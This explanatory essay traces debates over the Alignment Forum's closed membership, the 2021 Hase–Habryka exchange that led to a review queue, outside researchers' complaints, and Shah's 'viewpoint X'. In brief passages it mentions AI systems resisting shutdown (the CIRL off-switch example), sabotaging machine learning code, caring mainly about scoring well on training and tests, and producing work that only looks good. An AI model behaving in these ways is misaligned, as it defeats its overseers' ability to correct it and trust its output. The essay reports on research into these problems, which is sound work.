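He thought a closed Forum would have poorer discussions. As far as he could tell, for at least six months outsiders had no working way to apply. He didn't object to a high standard, but he expected that the team was missing people who would have contributed well, and nobody outside could see how many.

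He also feared for the field's reputation. In his account, most AI researchers still regarded worries about the long-term dangers of AI as fringe beliefs. Candidates for professorships left the subject out of their job talks because it would cost them an offer, except maybe at Berkeley. If those researchers found out that the field's main forum was effectively closed to industry, academia and independent researchers, they would presumably take it even less seriously. (This was 2021, and the description of academic hiring probably fits less well today.)

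Hase also objected to having to post on LessWrong first, because people who care about AI safety and members of LessWrong's "rationality" community are different groups, even if they overlap. He had an academic audience on Twitter and didn't want his survey to appear only on LessWrong, which he thought most newcomers would take for a site about something else. He imagined telling a colleague about a great AI safety forum, then explaining that to post there, the colleague would first have to post on a rationality forum and hope somebody noticed.

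The last drawback was political. LessWrong gave a prominent place to essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had become controversial after the New York Times wrote about him. Hase liked Alexander's writing, but thought that calling oneself a rationalist now signaled something about one's politics. If the public came to see AI safety as belonging to one side, as had happened with climate change, building support for the work would be much harder. He added that he might be worrying too much.

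Of the four concerns, the one about reputation is most relevant to skeptics. The researchers Hase had in mind already doubted that the subject deserved their time. A closed forum could confirm that opinion and keep them from applying, even if administrators never rejected anyone for their views.

### Habryka's defense

Habryka conceded the political risk almost entirely. He wrote that it was one of the things the team had discussed most when setting up the Forum, and that the connection with LessWrong had seemed worth the risk.

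He defended the closed membership much more firmly. The researchers the team consulted before the launch agreed almost unanimously that they wouldn't take part in an open online forum, because nearly all such forums are so poor. He thought the restriction was nearly the whole attraction for these researchers, because they could expect most of what they read to be good and could link to a Forum post without worrying about the comments under it.

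This explains well why the team built the Forum as it did, but it is weaker as a reply to Hase. The team was presumably consulting the researchers it hoped to attract, who could say what would make them join but weren't well placed to judge what the Forum would lose by leaving other people out.

Abram Demski, who had helped design the Forum, gave another reason for caution. He expected an open forum to attract many more weak posts and especially comments, though he admitted that LessWrong's comments were fairly good. An open forum might also do well for a while and then slowly get worse. The team could easily relax a strict policy later, but tightening a loose one would require hard decisions about who could stay. Demski's argument requires only that too much openness be harder to undo than too little, so it could hold even if the early members were wrong about the quality of outsiders' work.

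Hase called Habryka's comparison of members to curators a huge shift in how he understood membership. The comparison also made the refusal look less severe, since the team was not judging his work too poor for the Forum, where his survey already appeared.

#### Trial memberships

Hase had suggested that the team keep its standards high by giving newcomers a trial period. Habryka thought this would be worse than offering nothing. Trials take a lot of moderators' time, and almost everyone the team had consulted expected people to be disappointed or angry when a trial ended without membership, even after clear warnings. As an intern, he had himself been frustrated when no job offer came, even when employers had told him one was very unlikely, because he had invested so much by then.

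Hase understood the psychology but worried about how refusing to hold trials would look. When a community won't let anyone try it out, he tends to suspect that it isn't healthy enough to grow or doesn't want to. He stressed that both suspicions might be wrong, and that for him the good things about the AI safety community easily outweighed them. He was predicting how other academics would react.

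#### The connection with LessWrong

Habryka gave two practical reasons for keeping the sites together. Earlier online forums for alignment had usually failed because too few people visited them, and many of the researchers the team most wanted already read LessWrong. Hase found it plausible that the Forum would never have attracted enough people on its own.

He questioned whether it still needed the help three years later. He suggested that the Forum could have one channel for members and another for new posters, so that members would find promising newcomers on the Forum itself. Habryka was still afraid of losing too many readers, but his main obstacle was a shortage of staff. Sharing code and moderation between the sites saved a lot of work, his team was already overloaded, and he was struggling to manage even a team of that size. He would be much more willing to change the arrangement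 if he could hire a small team to work only on the Forum.

### Whether the Forum was more closed than a journal

Habryka argued that most academic discussion is also closed, so he wasn't very worried about the Forum's reputation among academics. He said alignment researchers held far more of their discussions in public than researchers in almost any other field he could think of. He asked which other fields had a comparable forum without very high standards for membership.

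Hase replied that he and Habryka meant different things by "closed". He meant that an ordinary person had no way to become a member, while Habryka seemed to mean that a piece of writing had to be very good before it became visible. In Hase's sense, no academic discussion is closed, since anyone can in theory get a paper accepted, attend the conference and join in. He thought it had been easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his survey onto the Forum.

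Habryka replied that Hase was comparing the wrong things. He likened becoming a member to joining a conference committee or becoming a journal editor, which he said is usually harder and more opaque. He compared submitting a paper to getting a post or comment onto the Forum, which only required writing it on LessWrong. He added that journals rarely let readers comment.

The table compares the venues from the point of view of someone who isn't a Forum member. The LessWrong column describes the site as it was in June 2021, before it began to screen newcomers' first contributions.

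| | Journal or conference | LessWrong | Forum in June 2021 | Forum since August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Anyone | Anyone with an account | Nobody directly, only through LessWrong | Anyone with an account |
| Who decides | Reviewers and editors | Nobody in advance | Any member or administrator who notices the piece | An administrator |
| How fast | Usually months | Immediately | Usually within a day for good comments, according to Habryka | Within three days, as promised |
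| Reasons for refusal | Usually, in the reviews | Not applicable | None promised | At least one sentence |
| Direct replies | Rarely in print, often in person at a conference | Yes | Only under one's own posts | After approval |

In June 2021 the Forum was faster than a journal, and its readers could discuss a piece as soon as it appeared. But an outsider couldn't formally submit anything and had no right to an explanation. Habryka gave more weight to the speed and discussion, and Hase to how outsiders were treated, so they could agree on nearly everything in the table and still disagree about which venue was more closed.

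Habryka thought that for someone outside academia, getting into a conference and meeting people there was much harder than commenting on LessWrong. Many computer scientists already have that access and no longer notice how hard it is to get. A professor who doubts AI risk may well find it easier to be heard at a conference, while an independent writer with the same doubts would probably do better on LessWrong.

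#### Rohin Shah's distinction

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who in 2019 was one of the few people able to promote posts, broadly agreed with Habryka about the facts but expected the Forum to look less open to academics than it was. He predicted that they would compare it with journals and conferences, which were far more open under their explicit rules.

He gave two arguments in the Forum's defense but thought neither would persuade anyone. The first was that the Forum is like the private conversations researchers have at a conference. But people who didn't follow the Forum wouldn't know that, he said, and Hase's survey really was close to a publishable literature review. The second was that academic peer review is less open than it looks, since newcomers have to follow unwritten norms that often have little to do with quality. He thought most academics don't believe this.

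Shah then suggested dropping the word "closed" and asking separately who could read a discussion and who could write in it. He had always thought the Forum was easier for the public to read than academic work, and the thread convinced him that it was also easier for the public to write in. Until then, he hadn't thought of posting on LessWrong as a way of submitting to the Forum, because he hadn't realized that anyone was carefully deciding which posts to promote. He still expected academics to see the Forum as more closed than academia.

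Shah's change of mind is good evidence for Hase's side. If someone with promotion powers hadn't seen LessWrong as the way into the Forum, a visiting academic could hardly be expected to. Another commenter didn't understand the confusion, since the FAQ was always pinned to the front page. A member replied that they read the Forum regularly and had never noticed the FAQ.

The founders had also compared the Forum with journals, so an academic had some reason to judge it by a journal's standards. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry about the Forum, quotes them as saying that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that they now expected an online forum to provide faster and more thorough peer review.

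*Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong post, reports that many alignment researchers, including Shah, also wished their field had more of a review process, as a journal does. The writer hesitated to set up anything official because researchers don't yet agree on the field's foundations, which makes it hard to agree on what counts as good work. The people planning an alignment journal face a similar problem. In the discussion under *an alignment journal coming soon*, they were still debating whether to accept very speculative philosophy, which would be especially hard for reviewers to judge. Anyone could submit to a journal, but researchers would still disagree about standards.

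Demski began by defending opaque standards but moved some way toward Hase's position as he read the thread. He wrote that he had been mixing up different senses of "open" and was now "fairly swayed" that the Forum should be more open in the sense Hase intended. He didn't know how to do this without creating too much work or losing other things the designers cared about.

### How the complaint led to the review queue

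When the thread began, the team was leaning against a queue because of the work involved and the effort rejected authors would waste. In the queue Habryka had in mind, moderators would hide each piece until they had reviewed it, then publish it on both sites or on neither. Authors might wait days without a response, and people who got no explanation for a rejection would be angry.

Hase replied that people already got no explanation. He wanted to be able to request promotion and to hear why a request had failed. He argued that one sentence would be enough if the team made clear in advance that authors wouldn't get more, and that anyone angry about a one-sentence reason would surely be angrier about none.

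In his next answer, Habryka proposed a trial of a system that met both requests. Non-members could submit work on the Forum itself, and an administrator would explain any rejection in one sentence. Each submission would appear on LessWrong immediately, which addressed his worry about authors waiting in silence. He said he would reverse the change if the team couldn't keep up.

The queue that opened in August matches the sketch on almost every point, including the use of LessWrong readers' reactions. The sketch called for a one-sentence explanation, and the finished system made one sentence the minimum. Authors waiting for a decision see their pending submissions on their profile page, instead of the small badge on their LessWrong post that the sketch proposed. The team also kept the suggestion that people who took part might later receive membership. Hase's complaint was very likely the main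 cause, given this overlap and the gap of only about two months between the thread and the launch.

The queue did little to address his concerns about LessWrong, though. When Habryka proposed it, he noticed that every submission would lead its author to LessWrong and strengthen the association between the two sites. He had considered letting authors submit only to the Forum, but thought that would be messy and complicated.

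### What can be concluded from the refusal

Hase's complaint about opacity is well supported. Habryka disputed his interpretation but not his chronology, and agreed that the process was confusing. The only answers Hase got before he went public came through a friend who was already a member, and an applicant without such a friend would have gone on waiting. Hase warned that a system so dependent on trust could look like an "old boys' club".

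The case also suggests that the standard depended on what the administrators knew. Habryka admitted a blind spot about Hase's field, and thought that once the team caught up he might feel "really silly" for having thought Hase fell short. A researcher who published mainly at conferences the administrators didn't follow was also less likely to get in through name recognition, however good the papers were.

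None of this is evidence that the Forum excludes skeptics. Habryka's reasons concerned Hase's publications and references, and nobody in the thread, including Hase, suggested that the team had turned him down for his opinions about AI risk. Hase said he wrote safety papers, and he wanted the field to have more public support. He regarded the AI safety community warmly even while criticizing it.

If anything, the case makes it harder to interpret the rejection of a skeptic. If, hypothetically, the team rejected 95 of every 100 applicants regardless of their views, a skeptic would almost certainly be rejected, but so would nearly everyone else. The team rejected Hase even though he was sympathetic to the field, had a member vouching for him and had co-written a survey that Habryka admired. If it also rejected a skeptic with a similar record, further evidence, such as a moderator's stated reason,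 would be needed to show that the skeptic's views influenced the decision.

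## Complaints from academics and other outside researchers

Hase's complaint got a long reply and led to the review queue. The other complaints about the Forum are mostly shorter and vaguer, and many are about LessWrong or the alignment field in general. People object to being unable to take part, not knowing what would get them in, having to go through LessWrong, or being turned away for their ideas. Only the last kind of complaint could show directly that the Forum shuts out skeptics, and there are few of those.

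### The membership rule as an example of insularity

The press has mentioned the membership rule at least once, in Celia Ford's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which Transformer announced on 4 December 2025.

Ford argues that researchers worried about existential risk found universities too slow and too short of computing power, so they built their own system of nonprofits, training programs and websites. She says this lets them work quickly, but the same few people fund, employ and befriend each other, and outsiders scrutinize their ideas too little. The Forum's membership rule is one of her examples.

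Ford describes the rule accurately but doesn't mention the routes open to non-members, so her readers could easily conclude that only members appear on the Forum. She also credits both sites with detailed, good-faith discussions of a kind that traditional venues rarely have.

Two academics told her why researchers like them stayed away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Neither comments on the membership rule, and the academics they describe would probably have stayed off the Forum under any rule. But Saphra said that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so a closed Forum probably frustrates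 more people now than in 2021.

Some of Transformer's readers disagreed with the article. One thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, because training programs now recruit well beyond the original community. The same reader doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. Another wrote that most participants in MATS, a program that pairs early-career alignment researchers with mentors, publish at a main conference. These replies are a stronger defense of the field than of the Forum, which still displays its criteria from 2021.

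The article isn't quite an outsider's view either. Ford discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the Forum's team lists among the organizations that employ members.

### Krueger on writing for outsiders

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger described urging AI safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues. He named the Forum and LessWrong as big parts of the community he meant. Transformer lists the reasons the researchers gave him for not publishing there: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and didn't want to.

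He then offered what he called a cynical thought, that researchers who don't publish have a moat around their work because anyone who wants to join in has to talk to them. They also avoid competition from people with more skill and experience, he said. He wasn't accusing anyone of planning this, and he thought the moat would form whatever people's motives were.

One commenter answered that newcomers only have to follow a link to the Forum, where everything is free to read, whereas academic journals do have barriers. Another's explanation was that academic writing is boring, so people exaggerate its drawbacks.

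Both replies seem reasonable to me, but free access doesn't help much if readers distrust the venue. One person had shown LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that, while others couldn't tell what the article meant. In a harsher comment, Krueger wrote that LessWrong had endorsed arguments that depend on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". He said machine learning researchers therefore place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which beginners are most overconfident.

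None of this makes Krueger a skeptic of high AI risk. In his LessWrong profile, written while he was at Cambridge, he says he is interested in any work that could reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI. A LessWrong user who sorted alignment researchers by outlook put him in a group that considers catastrophe more likely than not.

### A high bar and vague criteria

*How does one get invited to the alignment forum?* complains that applicants are told very little about what kind of work would give them a reasonable chance of membership. It accepts moderators using their judgment rather than fixed criteria, but says more detail would encourage people to work toward the standard. The 2021 FAQ only partly answers this complaint.

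Other LessWrong users thought the bar was in the wrong place. The commenter who called LessWrong "the actual alignmentforum" described the threshold for submitting to the Forum as "way, way, way too high". The commenter expected LessWrong to keep that role, whatever anyone insisted, unless the team restructured the sites.

Another complaint came from a user who wanted a place for long, rough notes on alignment and felt that decent posts about AI got lost on LessWrong. The user gave four recent examples, but agreed to drop one after someone replied that it was bad. The team wants a bar roughly because an outsider who is right about most of the good work being ignored may still include something weak.

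One proposed remedy would have changed how the community recognizes good work. A user suggested dividing LessWrong's readers into groups according to which comments they agree with, then giving more weight to posts that are popular across groups. Others compared this to Community Notes, the system that Twitter uses to decide which user-written corrections to show. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system collects users' ratings of each note.
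2. It estimates how generous each user is in general, and where each user and each note falls on the main line of disagreement between users.
3. It uses those estimates to separate the approval a note gets from one side from the approval it gets from everybody.
4. It shows the note if the general approval is high enough.

If the Forum chose posts or members this way, it would favor a skeptic respected by both worried and unworried readers over a writer admired by only one side. LessWrong's staff would have to cooperate, because only they and the voters can see who voted for what. Someone apparently close to the team replied in the discussion that the idea was "simmering in many people's heads".

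### Having to go through LessWrong

One author described on the Effective Altruism Forum how they had failed to get a first post onto LessWrong. The author had devised a metric for AI alignment and wanted criticism of it. They used the site's chat button, and a moderator continued the conversation in private messages. When the moderator stopped replying, the author emailed the team, got no answer, and posted in a public open thread, which led to a ban.

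According to the author, the moderators first found the post too simple and then, after revision, too complex. One moderator wrote that they didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The author blamed an echo chamber and wondered how many other newcomers the site had rejected in the same way.

The complaint is about a post rejected on LessWrong, not about the Forum's own decisions, since the author never got as far as the Forum. But the author quoted the Forum's promise that people who consistently contribute on LessWrong may become members, which is little use to someone who can't post there. The only outside reader who commented found the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow, and the author accepted this. The post probably failed because of how it was written, though the moderators could still have handled the author better.

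LessWrong's norms can also be a problem for experienced researchers. One user found it odd that they might require someone to read "the sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays about reasoning, before writing about interpretability on the Forum. A member of the LessWrong team replied that when the Forum opened, nearly everyone in alignment had read them. The team member didn't mind where people learned probability theory and philosophy of science, but preferred to read interpretability research by people who had read the sequences.

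The team member also wished that alignment researchers had another forum, because LessWrong would then be freer to shape its own culture and "a set of background assumptions". This wish is understandable in a community that wants to build on earlier work. But because skeptics dispute some of those assumptions, acting on it could turn a preference for familiar people into a preference for familiar opinions.

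### Being turned away for one's ideas

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI alignment, made the most serious complaint of this kind in a series of Twitter posts in about 2025. He said an economist had published a paper on alignment and then posted about it on LessWrong. LessWrong readers could take the paper to imply that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky believed, and Hadfield-Menell said they attacked its assumptions without ever considering what would follow if those assumptions were true. The economist asked him what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knew, never worked on alignment again.

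Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so nobody could check the story. Oliver Habryka doubted it because he considered LessWrong unusually good at separating "if X, then Y" from the claim that X is true. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, found it plausible. He pointed to a dismissive comment in which he thought Yudkowsky never addressed the premise of the post he was answering. Habryka agreed that the tone was dismissive but not that Yudkowsky had made the logical mistake.

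#### The dispute over a framework for alignment

Hadfield-Menell then used his own work as an example. In 2016 he and his co-authors, who included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, published a model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without initially knowing them. A related paper showed that this uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

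Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person, and the person knows which. Carrying out the plan is worth 0 on average, the same as shutting down. If the robot lets the person decide, she stops the plan only when it is harmful, so the average rises to 5. Once the robot knows for certain what the plan is worth, it gains nothing by letting her decide.

For years, people from LessWrong sought out Hadfield-Menell to explain that limit and tell him that CIRL doesn't solve alignment. He agreed with them. He had meant CIRL as a precise language for comparing ideas, and he found it exhausting to keep defending a claim he had never made. He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong would have a similar experience, but he offered no data.

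Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL. He thought the critics were mostly responding to Russell, who was better known and had made much stronger public claims for the approach. He added that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his own view on LessWrong.

Lawrence Chan, who had worked on related research at the same Berkeley center, took a position between them. He agreed that LessWrong users had discussed CIRL a great deal, but not very charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. He also recalled academic reviewers misreading this kind of work by treating a framework as an algorithm.

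I find Chan's account the most convincing. It supports the complaint about careless reading but weakens the claim that LessWrong is unusually bad, since professional reviewers made a similar mistake. People objected to what they saw as a false claim to have solved the problem, and Hadfield-Menell also thought that claim was false. The account gives little reason to think they objected to optimism itself.

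#### A hopeful result and a removed comment

In the same exchange, the researcher Michael Cohen complained that LessWrong had shown no curiosity about an AI agent he had designed, even though he could prove that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. He suspected that people looked for reasons to dismiss the work because accepting it would mean lowering their estimates of the risk. Habryka thought the paper was just very dense, and said that equally dense work with gloomier conclusions was ignored too. Cohen's post about this hopeful result is on the Forum, but he couldn't get people to discuss it.

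In one case, the Forum's staff also enforced manners against someone worried about AI, removing a comment that attacked people for being too relaxed about it. The commenter had mocked developers who take comfort from loose analogies, suggesting that anyone stupid enough to argue that way might not be smart enough to build anything dangerous. The comment stayed visible only on LessWrong. A moderator explained that the Forum should be a place where everyone relevant to alignment gets value from discussing their work, but admitted that pointing out a fundamental obstacle can look much like low-effort criticism.

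### Whether academia is easier to enter

Habryka compared LessWrong with academia again in his replies to Hadfield-Menell, this time stressing that outsiders may wait more than six months to hear from a journal and then get a confused rejection. Another participant replied that machine learning is more forgiving, with feedback in about a month.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong called the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown". A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defended peer review, pointing out that it has spread to practically every academic discipline and that governments rely on it whenever they can. The writer thought the people who chose it were about as good at designing institutions as effective altruists are,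 and had been doing it for longer.

Some people are now trying to combine the two systems. Hadfield-Menell said he had just run an alignment track with double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. A reader of Transformer cited a conference that the UK's AI Security Institute held to involve traditional academics, and a £15 million grant program that could fund only half the projects the institute wanted to support.

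The most ambitious attempt is the journal described in *an alignment journal coming soon*, apparently from early 2026. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, plan to pay reviewers and publish their names. The reviewers will write a guide to each accepted paper, explaining its intended audience, contributions and weaknesses. The editors hoped to open submissions in April at the earliest and eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. They already had enough money for the first year.

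The journal's reviewers are to judge papers mainly on whether they are sound and whether they deepen our understanding. A skeptic could therefore publish a good theoretical paper without having to impress several Forum members first. But the journal will begin with foundational research, so it would be a poor fit for most outside critics. Many of its reviewers will also presumably come from the existing alignment community.

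A commenter on *an alignment journal coming soon* said that even the announcement seemed to address LessWrong's users. The commenter cited phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and thought other academics might feel the post wasn't meant for them. One of the people behind the journal replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional language.

### Who complains

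Most of the people who complained work on AI safety or alignment themselves.

| Who complained | Main objection | View of AI risk, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Hase | An opaque process that depends on LessWrong | Works on AI safety |
| Krueger | Researchers don't write for outsiders | Wants to reduce the risk of extinction |
| Hadfield-Menell | People misread his work and argued with him about it | Works on alignment and thinks some versions of the problem are solvable |
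| Cohen | Nobody was curious about a hopeful result | Designs AI systems meant to avoid human extinction |
| The unnamed economist, according to Hadfield-Menell | Readers wouldn't consider his assumptions | Wrote a paper that readers could take as optimistic |
| The author on the Effective Altruism Forum | Couldn't get a first post approved | Proposed a way to measure alignment |

The economist is the only one who might be a skeptic, and his story is secondhand. People inside the field can also disagree with the standard view. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition than expected to traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Nine of the experts worried that the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments for AI risk.

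The table doesn't show that skeptics are treated well, because someone who thinks the field is confused has little reason to ask it to be more welcoming. If the Forum had put off 20 worried researchers and 20 skeptics, and half of the worried researchers complained in public but only one of the skeptics did, we would see ten times as many complaints from worried researchers as from skeptics.

The complaints are much better evidence that people without connections have a hard time. Hase got answers only through a friend, and the author with the alignment metric had nobody to ask. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for his own team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger from scratch. Busy Forum administrators have the same reason to prefer people they know, and that preference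 would keep out an unknown pessimist as easily as an unknown skeptic.

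## What dissenting members say about taking part

In 2019, Rohin Shah was one of the eight people who could move a non-member's post to the Alignment Forum, but he found it a discouraging place to write because he disagreed with most of its readers about how to do alignment research. Most people who complain about the Forum, unlike Shah, had trouble getting onto it.

Shah explained why in the comments on *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a post about LessWrong and the Forum that Wei Dai, an independent researcher, published no later than July 2019. Dai had recently been at a retreat with many alignment researchers, the vast majority of whom posted and commented much less than he would have liked, or not at all. He hadn't had a chance to ask them why, so he listed guesses, including harsh criticism, downvotes, the effort of writing and the risk of being wrong in public. Those could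 deter researchers whatever their opinions, but Shah added a reason that depends on which opinions a person has.

### Viewpoint X

Shah wrote that readers of the two sites mostly shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that he didn't really hold. At first he called these "the MIRI viewpoint". He then switched to "viewpoint X", because MIRI's name wasn't quite right and he had no precise definition to offer. When Dai asked for a clearer picture, Shah listed five features:

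- **Extreme superintelligence.** Researchers think mainly about AI systems that are vastly more capable than people.
- **Utility functions.** A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an agent that has one tries to get the highest number it can.
- **Working backward from a full solution.** Any idea has to connect to a complete solution of the problem through a series of logical steps. The alternative is to start from the methods available now and improve them.
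- **Exact precision.** Researchers treat alignment more like a scientific problem, where the answer has to be exactly right, than an engineering problem, where a good design tolerates errors.
- **Security mindset.** This is the habit, familiar from computer security, of assuming that a system will fail in any way it can.

Shah disagreed most with the emphasis on utility functions and exact precision, and found the other three reasonable in moderation. Dai pointed out that many MIRI researchers had themselves stopped demanding a logical path to a full solution, or said they had never demanded one. He also found it scary that almost nobody had a good idea how their current work connected to a full solution, and Shah agreed.

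This could spoil a discussion of, for example, a way to halve the number of harmful mistakes an AI system makes. A reader who thinks like an engineer would ask how to halve the number again, while a reader with viewpoint X would ask what a superintelligence would do with the mistakes that remain. Both questions are fair, but an author who only gets the second will learn little about how to improve the method.

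### Shah's evidence

Dai asked whether Shah saw the pattern in the votes, the posts or the replies. Shah said he saw it in all three.

Shah's evidence about votes came from his Value Learning sequence, a series of posts in three chapters. The third chapter contained the view he actually wanted to get across. He knew it didn't fit viewpoint X, so he wrote the first two chapters to help readers with that viewpoint understand why someone might hold his. The third chapter got fewer votes than most of the earlier material. Long series tend to lose readers as they go on, which could fully explain the drop, but Shah said the first-chapter posts on misspecification (giving an AI the wrong objective) also got fewer votes. He may have written those posts less well. He didn't give vote totals.

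Shah then looked at roughly the last 20 posts on the Forum. Leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, he classified every one as coming from viewpoint X. The sample is small, though. If one in ten Forum posts came from another viewpoint, a random set of 20 would still include none of them about 12 percent of the time. Shah also said he hadn't precisely defined viewpoint X, and nobody else in the discussion checked his classification.

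As for replies, he couldn't really remember any comment from outside viewpoint X.

One other researcher, who mostly didn't take part in discussions on either site, had gone through the list of Forum users and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the alignment field. This supports Shah, although the researcher borrowed his category and didn't say how they had sorted the names.

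Shah and Dai were arguing about research methods and background assumptions, not about how likely a catastrophe is, and Shah gave no probability in the exchange. But the two questions are related, because someone who thinks an alignment method has to be exactly right will usually be more pessimistic than someone who thinks it can survive errors. The second view is the engineering one, and the inside optimists share it when they argue that developers will have time to catch and correct mistakes. If the Forum discouraged people who thought like engineers, it probably discouraged some optimists too.

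### Why a dissenter writes less

Shah said that none of the five features strongly discouraged him from taking part, and that the main problem was how few people on the Forum held views close to his. He thought critical comments from people focused on precision and utility functions probably wouldn't be useful to him, but he would feel obliged to answer them, so posting created work for him with little benefit.

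Another participant said the obligation to respond arises because bystanders may assume that an author who doesn't respond has no good answer. Someone else compared the experience to discussing how a shade of green affects the look of an object and being told that green doesn't exist.

Shah also had better places than LessWrong or the Forum to discuss his work. He regularly talked elsewhere with people who shared his viewpoint or at least understood it well, many of them at CHAI. Even with someone who was active on the Forum, talking elsewhere could be much more efficient. He and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, once moved a disagreement from the comments to a private chat, and Shah estimated that they understood each other about five times faster there. In public he was expected to justify everything in some depth, while in the chat he only had to explain the points on which they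 disagreed. Outsiders couldn't follow the chat, though Shah posted a summary afterward.

This can narrow a forum's range of views even if the administrators are fair. For example, if 20 of 100 active members hold a minority view and each post gets 10 comments from a cross-section of the membership, a minority author can expect about two comments from people who share the view. If half of the 20 find this too few and stop writing, the remaining ten will get about one such comment per post. If half of them then stop too, only 5 of the 85 people still active will hold the minority view. Its share of active members will have fallen from 20 percent to about 6, though all 20 will still be on the membership list.

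Real people don't write only for readers who agree with them, so the decline might stop early or never start. People other than dissenters also kept quiet. Shah noted that MIRI researchers mostly didn't seem to engage much. Other people in the discussion said that writing takes much longer than talking, that a hasty comment would make them look bad, or that they couldn't stop checking for replies. These difficulties apply to everyone, but they are probably greater for a dissenter, who has more to explain.

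The researcher who had gone through the list of users had a different worry, that karma and the special badges for Forum members would gradually pull people's research taste toward whatever was popular on LessWrong. This researcher thought the field needed more people who worked things out independently. If the worry is right, dissenters who keep writing could still come to dissent less. Nobody in the discussion gave an example of this happening.

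### Dai's response

Dai took the problem seriously and suggested several remedies. He asked whether recruiting more researchers with other viewpoints would help. Shah thought this would make taking part more attractive to him, but he wasn't sure it was a good idea overall. He already found productive discussion hard, and he believed he understood viewpoint X very well compared with other people who rejected it. Some machine learning researchers who cared about safety had chosen not to engage with viewpoint X because they didn't expect to get anything out of it.

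Dai also asked whether readers should consider the arguments for other viewpoints more seriously. Shah said yes, "in an almost trivial sense", since he thought those viewpoints were more correct. But he suspected people who tried to reconstruct his position would at first get it wrong. He could think of other remedies, such as more in-person conversations or having people with viewpoint X study machine learning for a while, but he thought they would take a lot of effort and were unlikely to work.

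When Dai suggested a separate place for people who shared Shah's viewpoint, Shah wasn't sure that anyone needed to intervene, because he was already having those conversations with his colleagues at CHAI. Dai wanted the conversations online so that he, students and independent researchers could listen in. This is probably the best argument for caring about the problem, because Shah lost little by talking offline, but Forum readers missed the chance to see experts disagree.

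Dai encouraged Shah to keep taking part and get his ideas "out there", even if nobody was currently engaging with them usefully. Shah replied that this was the plan.

In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (30 July 2019), Dai gave researchers a more selfish reason to take part. He wrote that his best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums, and that commenting made him notice gaps in his knowledge, kept him up to date and led him to combine other people's ideas. He advised researchers to comment more, and to tell the administrators if something was stopping them. He admitted that he might be an extreme outlier in finding participation so easy. Some of these benefits don't depend on good replies, so a dissenter could get them too, though probably to a lesser extent if they find most of the discussion irrelevant.

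### Who stayed and who left

Shah kept to his plan. Years later he was still arguing with people who held other views, and from a position of considerable influence. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, his collection of short notes on LessWrong, he defended Google DeepMind's approach to safety. He disputed a critic's description of how the company wanted to use AI for alignment research, and compared this use of AI to hiring, which gets more work done but requires the people in charge to guard against work that only looks good.

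Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, mostly left LessWrong. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, he said he didn't want to be on the site anymore because it and parts of the rationality community didn't meet his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He had copied all 120 of his LessWrong posts to his own website. In April 2026 he still noted on his LessWrong profile that he didn't use the site much, although he commented there occasionally.

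He complained about LessWrong, but everything on the Forum also appears there, so he could hardly have left one site and stayed on the other. It's less clear whether he left because he was outnumbered. He put off explaining most of his concerns, and the ones he named are about how people behave rather than what they believe. People with unpopular opinions probably meet more uncharitable readers, so Shah's explanation could be part of why he left, but it could also be unrelated.

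Well-known contributors become less active for many reasons. A nostalgic note about LessWrong in *sunwillrise's shortform* lists several examples. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, hadn't been seriously active for seven years. Dai, who wrote an essay in praise of commenting, hadn't written a post in over a year, although he still joined discussions from time to time. A skeptic's silence is therefore weak evidence that the skeptic felt unwelcome.

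### The range of posts in 2026

Shah's description of the Forum's posts is probably out of date. In May 2026 PulseAugur's *Alignment Forum* page, an automated news tracker, listed nine recent items connected with the Forum. Six were about how neural networks work or behave:

- a method for splitting a language model's parameters into parts that people can interpret
- a benchmark for spotting sabotage in machine learning code
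- Anthropic's use of training data that shows good behavior in difficult ethical situations
- a proposed scientific theory of deep learning
- the complexity of what networks can compute
- a challenge to get Claude to complete exercises in Ancient Greek

Of the other three, one analyzed AIs that care mainly about scoring well in training and tests, one addressed how to tell guidance from manipulation, and one discussed moral action in artificial agents.

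Under a simple version of Shah's test, an item counts as viewpoint X if its summary shows at least two of his five features. None of the nine items qualifies. The item on guidance and manipulation comes closest, because it is about drawing a sharp line between two concepts. If half of all Forum posts still came from viewpoint X, the chance of finding none among nine random posts would be about 1 in 500. But these nine weren't chosen at random. A news tracker tends to pick up posts about new papers and named AI models, and a short summary can hide an author's assumptions.

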